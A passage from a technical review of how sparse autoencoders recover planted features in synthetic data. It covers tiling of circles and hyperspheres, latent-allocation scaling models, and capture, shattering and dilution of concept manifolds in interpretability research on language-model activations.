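Sparse probing did best, but its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, so it could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. It also does not use the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public Gemma-2-2b SAE among its latents, so that nearly every latent added the wrong direction, the sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857. A good score is therefore no evidence that the decoder directions are free of merging.

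### A test with correlated blocks

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an SAE's dictionary reflects groups of correlated features. Its design, KronSAE, sorts latents into groups called heads and computes each latent from two inputs, $u$ and $v$. The latent equals $\sqrt{uv}$ if both inputs are positive and zero otherwise, so it acts like a logical AND. Latents in the same head tend to fire together because they share inputs.

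The synthetic data have 256 features in correlated blocks. A small network compresses them into 64 dimensions, and the SAEs, with 256 latents and an L0 of 8, train on the compressed data. The score compares the table of similarities between decoder directions, $C$, with the planted covariance matrix, $S$:

$$\text{RV} = \frac{\text{tr}(SC)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(S^2)\,\text{tr}(C^2)}}$$

Across eight covariance matrices, a TopK SAE scored 0.12 on average, and four versions of KronSAE had averages from 0.17 to 0.30. The compressing network's own directions scored 0.59, so even the best KronSAE lost much of the available structure.

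Kurochkin and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check on data whose structure suits KronSAE. The score can show that latents fall into groups like the planted ones, but not that any single latent matches a planted feature. The result is evidence that an ordinary TopK SAE discards information about which features belong together, but only weak evidence that KronSAE recovers the planted features.

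### When planted directions resemble one another

In all the recovery scores so far, a high cosine similarity counts as success. This works when the planted directions are nearly perpendicular, as in SynthSAEBench-16k, but can fail badly when they are not.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, varied the similarity of the planted directions in a small test with 16 features in eight dimensions. They built each direction from a random part $r_i$ of its own and a part $u$ that all 16 share:

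$$d_i \propto \sqrt{1-\rho}\; r_i + \sqrt{\rho}\; u$$

The parameter $\rho$, which is called a correlation, controls how similar the feature directions are, not how often the features fire together. The tests compared $\rho = 0$ with $\rho = 0.7$, and used one, two or four active features per input, with the SAE's L0 set to match that number.

They caution that the score is hard to interpret when the true directions are similar, because one learned direction can resemble several of them. For example, if all 16 latents pointed along the shared part $u$ at $\rho = 0.7$, each would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.7} = 0.84$ with every planted direction. The average over one-to-one matches would also be about 0.84, even though the dictionary doesn't separate the features. At $\rho = 0$, the same dictionary would score close to zero. In one of their other tests, with unrelated directions, the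 best training method also scored 0.84.

One-to-one matching doesn't help, because each copy pairs with a different feature. Xiao and Wilson therefore compare training methods only at the same value of $\rho$. It would be fairer to subtract the score a collapsed dictionary gets, or to also check whether each latent fires on the right inputs.

Xiao and Wilson mainly study how stretching the space in which an SAE trains affects recovery. A language model's final layer amplifies some directions more than others when it turns activations into output scores. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, the same error counts 10,000 times as much along the first. With unrelated planted directions, stretching the space this way lowered the average recovery score from 0.913 to 0.506, and undoing the stretch before training restored it. But when they planted the features in the stretched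 space, undoing the stretch lowered the score from 0.836 to 0.482 in a shorter training run. In both cases, recovery was better when the SAE trained in the space where the features were planted.

Undoing the stretch still gave higher average recovery in 10 of the 12 combinations of similarity, number of active features and learning rate. It didn't in the other two, so stretching alone doesn't determine the outcome, even when the features come from the unstretched space.

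### How closely the data resemble a language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of their activations to those in a layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. They did not calibrate the correlations, the hierarchy or the number of features to any real model, and write that they don't know how to. The weak effect of correlation on F1 is therefore not an estimate of its effect in a language model.

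They point out that their ranking of SAE types agrees with results on language models, including the *SAEBench* results for Matryoshka SAEs. This suggests that the synthetic data have something in common with real activations. It doesn't help with calibration, though, because the broad ranking was the same in every variation they tried, so it would have agreed with the language-model results at any of those settings.

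The dataset also leaves out structure that could change the results. Its feature directions overlap only by accident, so related features are no closer together than unrelated ones. Every feature is a single direction, with no circles or other curves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features but expect evaluating SAEs on them to be difficult. Curved features would also raise the problem with similar directions, because neighbouring points on a curve have nearly the same direction.

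## How a dictionary covers a circle, and what that costs the other features

The evidence on how SAEs handle curved features comes from small tests. The smallest uses one planted circle, with points $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ at every angle $\theta$. Latent values can't be negative, so four latents, one for each end of each axis, reconstruct the whole circle exactly. An SAE with more than four latents often spreads them around the circle so that each fires on one stretch of it, which is called *tiling*. A latent that covers part of the circle can't also represent another feature, so tiling leaves fewer latents for the other features.

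### How much tiling saves

The calculation below shows why tiling lowers the loss, and why it does so only slightly. It does not come from the papers discussed in this section.

Place $n$ decoder directions of length one evenly around the circle, at least four of them, with an angle $\delta = 2\pi/n$ between neighbours. A point at an angle $\phi$ past direction $w_1$, on the way to its neighbour $w_2$, is exactly

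$$x = \frac{\sin(\delta-\phi)}{\sin\delta}\,w_1 + \frac{\sin\phi}{\sin\delta}\,w_2$$

The two values add up to $\cos(\phi - \delta/2)/\cos(\delta/2)$. This sum is 1 when the point lies on a decoder direction and largest when it lies halfway between two. Averaged over the circle, the L1 is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

The table also gives the squared error when only the nearest latent fires, at its best value.

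| Latents on the circle | Mean L1, two nearest latents | Mean squared error, nearest latent only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

The L1 can't fall below 1, because a weighted sum of unit vectors can't be longer than the sum of the weights. Going from four latents to eight already achieves 80% of the possible reduction.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, going from four latents to eight on the circle lowers the loss by about 0.022 each time the circle is active. Using the four extra latents for four rare features of strength 1 would lower the loss by 0.9 each time one of those features occurs. Tiling is therefore the better use of the four latents only if the circle is more than about 165 times as common as each rare feature. For the step from 8 to 24 latents, the threshold is about 2,900 times. So an SAE should tile a circle finely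 only if the circle is extremely common or there is nothing else left to learn.

An L0 penalty favors tiling for a different reason. The exact code has two active latents at almost every point, whatever $n$ is, so adding latents reduces the penalty only if the SAE uses one latent per point, which leaves some reconstruction error. If each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss, the one-latent code has a lower total loss than the exact code once the circle has six or more latents.

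These savings are upper limits for evenly spaced latents that reconstruct exactly, because a ReLU encoder can't compute the exact code for most values of $n$. In the exact code, each latent's activation peaks sharply at its decoder direction, while a ReLU latent with a negative bias has a rounded peak. If each of eight such latents reaches 1 at its own direction and 0 at its neighbours' directions, the reconstruction is 37% too long halfway between neighbouring directions. With four latents and no bias, the ReLU code is exact.

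### Circles and hyperspheres

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on planted shapes of this kind, which they call *feature manifolds* (a manifold is a continuous shape, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere). On a circle of radius 1, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty behaved much as the calculation suggests. The decoder directions spread around the circle with 4, 8 and 24 latents. As the number of latents grew, each fired on a narrower arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents were used on the circle.

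Surfaces with more dimensions take far more latents to cover. On hyperspheres, the higher-dimensional equivalents of a sphere's surface, the loss fell slowly as latents were added, and in the higher-dimensional cases it was still falling at 10,000 latents. For hyperspheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of roughly −0.05 on a log-log plot between 100 and 10,000 latents. At that rate, increasing the number of latents a hundredfold lowers the loss by about a fifth. JumpReLU SAEs gave similar curves.

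Michaud and colleagues doubt that such solutions are better for interpretability, even though they have the lowest loss. Dividing a circle of continuous angles into twenty-four narrow arcs is arbitrary, since rotating all the latents by a few degrees would give an equally good dictionary.

However, networks may sometimes divide a circle this way themselves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) points to a vision model in which about ten neurons each respond to curves in a particular range of orientations, although two neurons could encode the orientation as a sine and a cosine. In the same update, Chris Olah and Josh Batson described very preliminary work on a small network that represents many features arranged around a circle. They suggested that "emergent discretization" might be what researchers mean by features. If a network divides the circle itself, latents that match its division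 would be an accurate description rather than an artefact.

### When the strength varies

The circle and hyperspheres above are hollow, with every point at the same distance from the origin. Michaud and colleagues also sampled points at distances between 0.5 and 2, so that the feature had a strength as well as a position. With these points, unlike the hollow shapes, the loss of both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, probably because the SAE had learned one latent for each end of each axis. In a plane, these are the four latents of the simplest solution.

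A circle whose radius varies may be more realistic than one with a fixed radius. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah argues that if a representation is linear, making a feature more intense should scale it. Each point on the circle then becomes a ray from the origin, and only movement around the circle changes the meaning. Michaud and colleagues add that Engels and colleagues saw the radius vary in real language-model features.

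Michaud and colleagues report the plateau but don't derive it, so the following explanation is an inference. Tiling needs latents that fire on narrow arcs of the circle, and a thresholded latent can do this only if its threshold matches the strength of the input.

Eight JumpReLU latents can cover a circle of radius 1 without overlapping if each computes $w_j \cdot x$ and has a threshold of 0.92, so that it fires within about 22.5 degrees of its own direction. If the feature's strength is 0.5 instead of 1, $w_j \cdot x$ never exceeds 0.5, so no latent fires. If the strength is 2, each latent fires within about 62 degrees, so two or three are active at once and the reconstruction is much too long. A ReLU latent with a negative bias has the same problem.

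Without thresholds or biases, a ReLU code can work at every strength, because doubling the input doubles every value. But each latent then fires on exactly half the circle, and extra latents no longer lower the L1. To see this, suppose latent $j$ has the value $\text{ReLU}(u_j \cdot x)$ and adds a direction $w_j$ of length one. If the SAE reconstructs both $x$ and $-x$ exactly, subtracting one equation from the other gives

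$$\sum_j (u_j \cdot x)\, w_j = 2x$$

for every $x$. In $d$ dimensions this means that the products $u_j \cdot w_j$ add up to $2d$, so the lengths of the encoder vectors $u_j$ add up to at least $2d$. If the inputs point equally often in all directions, the average value of each latent is proportional to the length of $u_j$. The average L1 therefore has a minimum, and $2d$ latents along the two ends of each axis reach it. For a circle of radius 1, the minimum is 1.27 with any number of latents.

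This matches the number of latents at which the loss levelled off. The explanation is incomplete, since the trained SAEs had biases and did not have to reconstruct exactly. By the same argument, tiling should return gradually as the range of strengths narrows, but Michaud and colleagues tested only a fixed strength and the range from 0.5 to 2.

The plateau may not extend to TopK SAEs, which Michaud and colleagues did not test on these shapes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that ReLU and JumpReLU latents fire on half-spaces (one side of a flat boundary), while TopK latents fire on regions defined by angle. TopK selection depends on how latents rank against one another. Without biases, doubling an input's strength doubles every latent's value before selection and leaves their order unchanged, so the arcs stay the same at every strength. If a TopK SAE can use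 only one latent for the circle, it can therefore reduce its error by tiling even when the strength varies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds a similar difference between TopK and L1 SAEs trained on a language model, where many manifolds share one dictionary.

### Curves that twist through more dimensions

The plateau also depends on the planted points filling their subspace. A circle can instead bend through extra dimensions, and Michaud and colleagues were unsure how such "ripples" would affect their results.

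A small calculation, again not from the paper, suggests that ripples could bring tiling back. Consider the closed curve

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta)$$

A ReLU latent without a bias that adds the first and third coordinates outputs $\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta)$, which is positive only when $\theta$ is within 60 degrees of zero. It therefore fires on a third of the curve instead of half, and on the same arc at every strength. Adding higher-frequency coordinates would allow narrower arcs. An encoder can make such arcs, but this calculation doesn't show whether an SAE would lower its loss by using them.

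At least one curve in a language model has ripples and latents that tile it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model's activations represent the number of characters since the last line break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance.

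Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. They found ten latents that follow the character count. One fires at counts of about 35 to 55 and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Two or three are active at a time. Together, the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

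The ten latents that tile the curve are a tiny share of the dictionary. The character count is relevant to nearly every word in text of this kind, so it should attract extra latents if finer tiling kept reducing the training loss. Gurnee and colleagues selected latents whose average activation varied smoothly and strongly with the count, so they may have missed latents that respond to the count only in particular contexts.

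### Sharing latents between features

An SAE for a language model has to divide its latents among many features. Olah argues in the 2024 update that current dictionaries miss most of the rare ones. An SAE with 13 million features had some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the language model also contained information about small coffee shops there. Olah suggests that features for such shops might be too rare for a dictionary to find. Tiling could make this worse if common manifolds take up latents that could otherwise represent rare features.

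Michaud and colleagues study the trade-off with a model from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which describes how a neural network divides its capacity among parts of its training data. In their version, feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs. If the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents, its average loss when present is $L_i(n_i)$. The best dictionary with $N$ latents minimises

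$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The loss splits into separate terms like this only under three strong assumptions: each latent responds to one feature alone, its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces are perpendicular. Composed latents, merged latents and absorption all break the first assumption. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge the problem with absorption and with overlapping features. The model also relies on training finding the best allocation, which did not always happen in small planted tests.

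When all features are simple directions with strength 1, a feature without a latent has a loss of 1, and a feature with one latent has a loss of $\lambda$. More latents for the same feature don't reduce the loss further, so each additional latent learns a new feature, and an SAE with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common features. If frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the features still missing contribute a loss proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

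For manifolds, suppose instead that every feature's loss falls gradually, as $L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent lowers the total loss equally wherever the SAE uses it. Otherwise, moving a latent from one feature to another would help. This gives

$$p_i\,\beta\,n_i^{-\beta-1} = \text{constant}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \quad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

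The SAE has found a feature if the feature gets at least one latent. Setting $n_i = 1$ gives the number of features found, $D(N)$, which depends on whether $\beta$ is larger or smaller than $\alpha$.

If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma > 1$, and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ approaches a fixed total however many features the SAE finds. Each common feature therefore keeps a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows. Setting $N i^{-\gamma}$ equal to a constant gives

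$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times the width finds only five times as many features. The constants, which the paper leaves out, further lower the number of features found. By the same formulas, the most common feature takes up about a third of all latents. A dictionary of 1 million latents finds about 7,500 features, and one of 10 million finds about 37,500.

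If $\alpha < \beta$, the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ keeps growing as the SAE finds more features, and the share of latents on any one feature shrinks towards zero. The number of features found is then proportional to $N$, with $(\beta-\alpha)/(1+\beta)$ features per latent. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, the SAE would find half as many features as it has latents.

The total loss falls smoothly in both cases, as $N^{-\beta}$ when $\beta$ is smaller and as $N^{-\alpha}$ when $\alpha$ is smaller. A smooth improvement in reconstruction as SAEs get wider is therefore not evidence that they are finding more features.

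### One manifold among discrete features

The derivation gives every feature the same loss curve, which is unrealistic because many features are probably single directions. Michaud and colleagues therefore simulated a case in which only the most common feature is a manifold, with a loss that falls as $n^{-\beta}$. Each other feature needs only one latent. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Nearly all of the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

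This was a calculation of the best allocation and did not involve training an SAE. Its result depends on $\beta$. If the SAE stops adding latents to the manifold when a new discrete feature would lower the loss by the same amount, then ignoring the sparsity cost of the new latent,

$$\beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)} = i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents on the manifold and $i$ is the rarest feature found. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the slope measured on hyperspheres, this formula gives about 2.9 million features, close to the simulated 3 million. With a $\beta$ of 1/3, it gives about 22 million.

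The simulation also assumes that the loss on the manifold keeps falling towards zero as more latents are assigned to it. If the loss levels off after a few latents, as it did on planted manifolds with varying strength, the SAE stops assigning latents to the manifold and finds almost as many features as it has latents.

### Estimating how fast frequencies fall

Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate $\alpha$ from Gemma Scope by ranking latents from most to least active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, firing rates fell with a slope of −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. They wrote that if each latent matched one feature, these slopes would imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

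That conversion appears to be a mistake. In their notation the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 give $\alpha$ values of about −0.43 and −0.26. Any positive $\beta$ is larger than both, so these estimates, taken literally, would put SAEs in the regime where they keep finding features.

It shouldn't be taken literally, though, because latents don't match features one to one. Michaud and colleagues mention absorption, composed latents and tiling as possible distortions. Tiling would itself make the slope flatter, because each latent on a manifold fires on only part of the manifold's inputs. An SAE with a serious tiling problem could therefore have a flat slope even if the true feature frequencies fell steeply.

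Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, comes from language models rather than SAEs. A language model's loss falls as a power of its number of parameters, with published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34. If larger models improve by learning rarer features, these exponents might equal $\alpha$.

The next table uses the formula for $D(N)$ to show how much these uncertainties matter. It gives the factor by which the number of features grows when the width increases tenfold.

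| $\alpha$ | With $\beta = 0.05$ | With $\beta = 1/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.34 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

### Estimating how fast the loss on a manifold falls

The larger value of $\beta$ in the table is probably better for hyperspheres. The slope of 0.05 describes the total loss, which can't approach zero because the L1 penalty remains even when the reconstruction is perfect. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and points at distance 1, the lowest possible loss is 0.0975, and extra latents can reduce only the loss above that minimum.

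On a circle, the part of the mean L1 above 1 falls as $n^{-2}$. A similar argument for a surface with $D$ dimensions gives $n^{-2/D}$, because the excess is proportional to the square of the distance between neighbouring latents, which shrinks as $n^{-1/D}$. The surface of a hypersphere in seven dimensions has $D = 6$, so the excess falls as $n^{-1/3}$. A rough extrapolation from the loss with 14 latents, two per dimension, then predicts a slope of about 0.07 for the *total* loss between 100 and 10,000 latents. This is close to the measured 0.05, so the small slope doesn't show that the reducible part of the loss falls that slowly.

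The floor doesn't affect where the next latent is most useful, so only the exponent for the reducible part matters for sharing latents. On this estimate, circles would be harmless at any plausible $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, tiling would cause runaway growth only on hollow surfaces with more than four dimensions.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, give the same warning about fits that ignore a floor. They also measured loss curves on 150 planted manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions, each in a 128-dimensional space. They could vary each manifold's curvature independently of its dimension. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and widths from 256 to 4,096, and measured reconstruction error with no sparsity penalty.

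For curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error that remained at the largest width, curvature explained 51% of the variation and the number of dimensions explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat manifolds almost perfectly. Zaher and colleagues left out manifolds with six or fewer dimensions because 32 active latents can cover both their flat directions and the main directions in which they bend.

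These results support the idea that $\beta$ depends on a manifold's shape. They don't give a value of $\beta$ for the allocation model, because each SAE had only one manifold to represent and always used 32 latents, many more than a language-model SAE could devote to one feature.

Zaher and colleagues also analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all layers of two Gemma 2 models. The error fell more slowly with width in layers whose activations were more strongly curved, and curvature predicted this better than layer depth did. This links curved structure to SAE scaling in real models, but only by correlation, and SAEs of different widths had different amounts of training. The analysis also does not show which features the extra latents represent.

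### Looking for tiles in trained dictionaries

If latents tile a manifold, neighbouring latents should have similar decoder directions. To check for this, Michaud and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its closest neighbour's in Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The similarities were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high.

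Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to another latent. In one SAE with 262,000 latents, the closest neighbour of every such latent was dead, meaning it never fired across more than 250 million tokens (words or word fragments). So these pairs were not dividing a manifold between them. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wondered whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold of these characters and the L0 penalty had then eliminated latents that came too close together.

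The result was different for the vision model Inception-v1, where a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 latents in an L1 SAE had a very similar neighbour. But these latents may be duplicates, since an L1 penalty barely discourages splitting one latent's value between two identical ones.

The check detects finely tiled circles well, but it could miss the shapes that take the most latents. Neighbouring latents on a circle reach a cosine of 0.97 once the circle has about 26 of them. If 10,000 latents lie at random on a hypersphere in seven dimensions, the cosine between closest neighbours is only about 0.96, and even spacing would make it lower. The Gemma result is therefore evidence against heavy tiling of circles and other simple curves, but not of surfaces with many dimensions.

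Michaud and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether real SAEs lose many features to tiling, because they know neither the true feature frequencies nor the geometry of real manifolds. They think the plateau at varying strengths is probably the strongest argument against it. A more direct test would be to count the latents on one known manifold as the dictionary gets wider. Gurnee and colleagues come closest to this. They found the character-count latents in dictionaries of different sizes, although some of these latents split according to the line width of the text.

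## Several curved features at once

In the tests so far, each SAE was trained on a single planted circle, hypersphere or other curved surface. A language model's activation probably combines several curved features, so an SAE also has to separate them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues studies such mixtures. On planted data, their SAEs represented a manifold in three different ways, depending on how many latents could be active at once. On Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs generally spread each manifold over many overlapping latents.

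### A sum of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues start from the linear representation hypothesis and replace its directions with manifolds. In their *additive mixture of manifolds*, an activation is

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i = \gamma_i(\theta_i)\,V_i + b_i$$

where $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on the input. The parameter $\theta_i$ gives a position on manifold $i$, such as an angle on a circle. The function $\gamma_i$ turns that position into coordinates, the matrix $V_i$ places the coordinates in activation space, and $b_i$ is a constant offset. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the sum reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Michaud and colleagues used nearly the same model. Bhalla and colleagues chose it because it allows exact definitions, and they don't claim that real networks follow it.

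The *intrinsic dimension* of a manifold is the number of parameters needed to specify a point on it. Its *embedding dimension* is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle specifies a point, but an embedding dimension of 2. A helix has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 3, and the torus (the surface of a doughnut) in these tests has 2 and 4.

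The embedding dimension determines how many directions an SAE needs to span a manifold. If the SAE tiles the manifold instead, the number of tiles depends on the intrinsic dimension. Halving the width of every tile doubles the number needed to cover a circle and quadruples the number needed to cover a sphere.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a group of latents can represent a manifold:

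- In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold. The latents work like coordinate axes.
- In *shattering*, each latent fires on its own region and the regions barely overlap. Moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next one on.
- In *dilution*, several latents fire at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. The groups overlap heavily, but no small fixed group is enough for the whole manifold. The total number of latents is often about ten times the embedding dimension.

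Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. An SAE can reconstruct accurately with any of the three, so a low error does not show which one it has learned.

The formal definition of capture requires a group $G$ of at most $k$ latents, where $k$ is the embedding dimension, with

$$\Big\| m - \sum_{j \in G} f_j w_j \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } m \text{ on the manifold}$$

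This limit is too strict for an ordinary SAE, whose latent values can't be negative. Two perpendicular latents explain only half the variance of a circle centred on the origin, and no pair can explain more than three quarters. An exact reconstruction needs at least three latents, and the simple solution for a single circle uses four.

An SAE trained on a single circle could avoid this by using its bias to shift the whole circle into the region that two latents can reach. In a mixture, the bias also applies when the circle is absent, so the two latents would have to stay on all the time to cancel it.

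### When a good dictionary guarantees capture

A theorem in the same work gives conditions for capture. It uses the dictionary's *coherence* $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions. Suppose a manifold has embedding dimension $k$, and let $V$ be the matrix that places it in activation space. The theorem assumes that

$$\text{span}\{w_j : j \in G\} = \text{span}(V), \qquad |G| = k, \qquad \mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

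In words, exactly $k$ of the decoder directions span the manifold's flat space, and the dictionary has low coherence, meaning no two of its directions are too similar. If the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most $\lambda$, then those $k$ latents alone reconstruct it with an error of at most a constant times $\lambda$. Low coherence prevents a few other latents from approximating a combination of those $k$.

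The coherence condition is strict. The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for the torus, and the closest pair among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions exceeds both, with a cosine of about 0.4. The condition also excludes the four-latent solution for a circle, because latents at opposite ends of an axis have an absolute cosine of 1.

The theorem also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised one, *orthogonal matching pursuit*. Like a matching pursuit SAE, it picks latents one at a time, but it recalculates all their strengths after each choice and allows them to be negative. A trained encoder has to choose its latents in a single step and may choose the wrong ones even if the dictionary is right. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right $k$ directions. It shows that capture is possible under these conditions, but gives no reason to expect that training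 will produce such a dictionary.

### Forty-eight planted manifolds

To find out what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues planted eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each kind came in six versions with different sizes or proportions, making 48 manifolds. They placed each manifold at random in a 128-dimensional space, centred on the origin, and scaled them all to the same average size. Without this scaling, an SAE would have used most of its capacity on the largest shapes.

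Each of the two million training inputs was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The team trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and budgets from 3 to 25 active latents.

The main score, *restricted $R^2$*, measures how well a few latents account for one manifold:

1. Take the inputs on which the manifold is active, together with the manifold's own contribution $m$ to each.
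2. Pick $n$ latents one at a time, always choosing the decoder direction that explains the most of the remaining variance in $m$.
3. Set all other latents to zero and decode the rest to get $\hat m^{(n)}$.
4. Calculate the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m - \hat m^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum \|m - \bar m\|^2}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average contribution. A score near 1 when $n$ equals the embedding dimension would mean capture. The team tried values of $n$ up to the embedding dimension plus two, which for a circle is enough for the four-latent solution.

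They also counted how many latents fired on at least 10% of a manifold's points and measured how far each latent's region spread across the manifold. By these measures, SAEs with the smallest budgets shattered the manifolds, those with intermediate budgets captured them, and those with large budgets diluted them.

The budget at which capture occurs is less clear. Restricted $R^2$ was highest at about four active latents, or one per active manifold. But four of these manifolds have an average total of 10.5 embedding dimensions, so an SAE that used latents as coordinate axes would need about ten active latents. When the team grouped latents by their firing patterns, the groups matched the planted manifolds best at budgets of about 8 to 16, which fits this estimate better. The peak at four may partly reflect the score, which keeps only a few latents and so penalises any SAE that spreads its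 representation of a manifold over more.

The test is also easier than a language model. Bhalla and colleagues say that superposition arises when the features' embedding dimensions add up to more than the dimensions of the space. If each line segment takes one dimension, those in their test add up to 126, just below the 128 available. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which introduces dictionaries made of groups of directions, uses a more crowded test with 128 planted factors, half of them curved, in 128 dimensions.

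The random choice of manifolds also means that no two tend to occur together. Correlated simple features can produce composed or merged latents, but this test can't show whether correlated manifolds do the same.

### How the encoder limits a latent's region

An SAE can tile a manifold only with regions its encoder can produce, which are half-spaces for ReLU and JumpReLU latents and angular regions for TopK latents. Hindupur and colleagues used planted clusters to test the consequences of this limit. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent should isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from all the others.

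They also designed an alternative called SpaDE, which uses distance. Each latent has a prototype $p_j$, a point in activation space, and the latent values are

$$f = \text{sparsemax}\big(-s\,\|x - p_1\|^2,\; -s\,\|x - p_2\|^2,\; \dots\big)$$

Sparsemax turns these scores into nonnegative values that add up to 1. It assigns zero to prototypes that are much further from the input than the closest ones, so each latent fires only near its prototype. The learned number $s$ controls how many latents fire.

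The first test has six round clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. Each input comes from one cluster. With 128 latents, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that detected an outer cluster with an F1 score of 1, but none that detected an inner cluster with a score above 0.5. SpaDE had latents that scored 1 for both.

The geometry explains most of the failure. An inner cluster at $(1, 0)$ lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one outer cluster. The best such half-plane contains exactly one, which gives precision 1/2, recall 1 and F1 0.67. The trained SAEs did somewhat worse. A latent that fired on an inner cluster and both of its outer neighbours would score 0.5.

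TopK SAEs did poorly on both kinds of cluster on average, although their best latent detected an outer cluster well. When Hindupur and colleagues allowed many active latents, TopK reconstructed the data better than the other designs by using two latents as axes for the whole plane. They count this as a failure because neither latent identifies a cluster. But by the definition of capture, two latents that span a two-dimensional shape are the ideal result. Which standard is better depends on whether the planted feature is a set of separate states or a continuum, and an SAE's training objective contains no information about which it is.

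A second test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only if its budget of active latents was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE SAEs could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and at one setting SpaDE used almost exactly as many latents as each cluster had dimensions.

The same limitation probably affects the mixtures of manifolds. Four line segments have four embedding dimensions in total, while four tori have 16. A TopK SAE with a budget of 10 has too many latents for the segments and too few for the tori, so it could dilute some manifolds and shatter others. BatchTopK SAEs, whose budget applies only on average, might reduce this problem, but neither set of planted tests included them.

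### Landmarks and combinations

In both of Hindupur and colleagues' tests, only one cluster is present at a time, which suits SpaDE. Bhalla and colleagues show why this kind of dictionary has trouble when several manifolds are active. They call it *point-based* because each dictionary entry is a position, or *landmark*, in activation space, and the reconstruction is a weighted average of landmarks. In an ordinary SAE, the entries are directions, and the reconstruction adds their contributions together.

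Suppose two manifolds, $\mathcal{M}_1$ and $\mathcal{M}_2$, lie in perpendicular subspaces, and every input is the sum of a point from each. These sums form a joint shape. If the landmarks cover the joint shape to within a distance $\varepsilon$, every landmark $P$ satisfies

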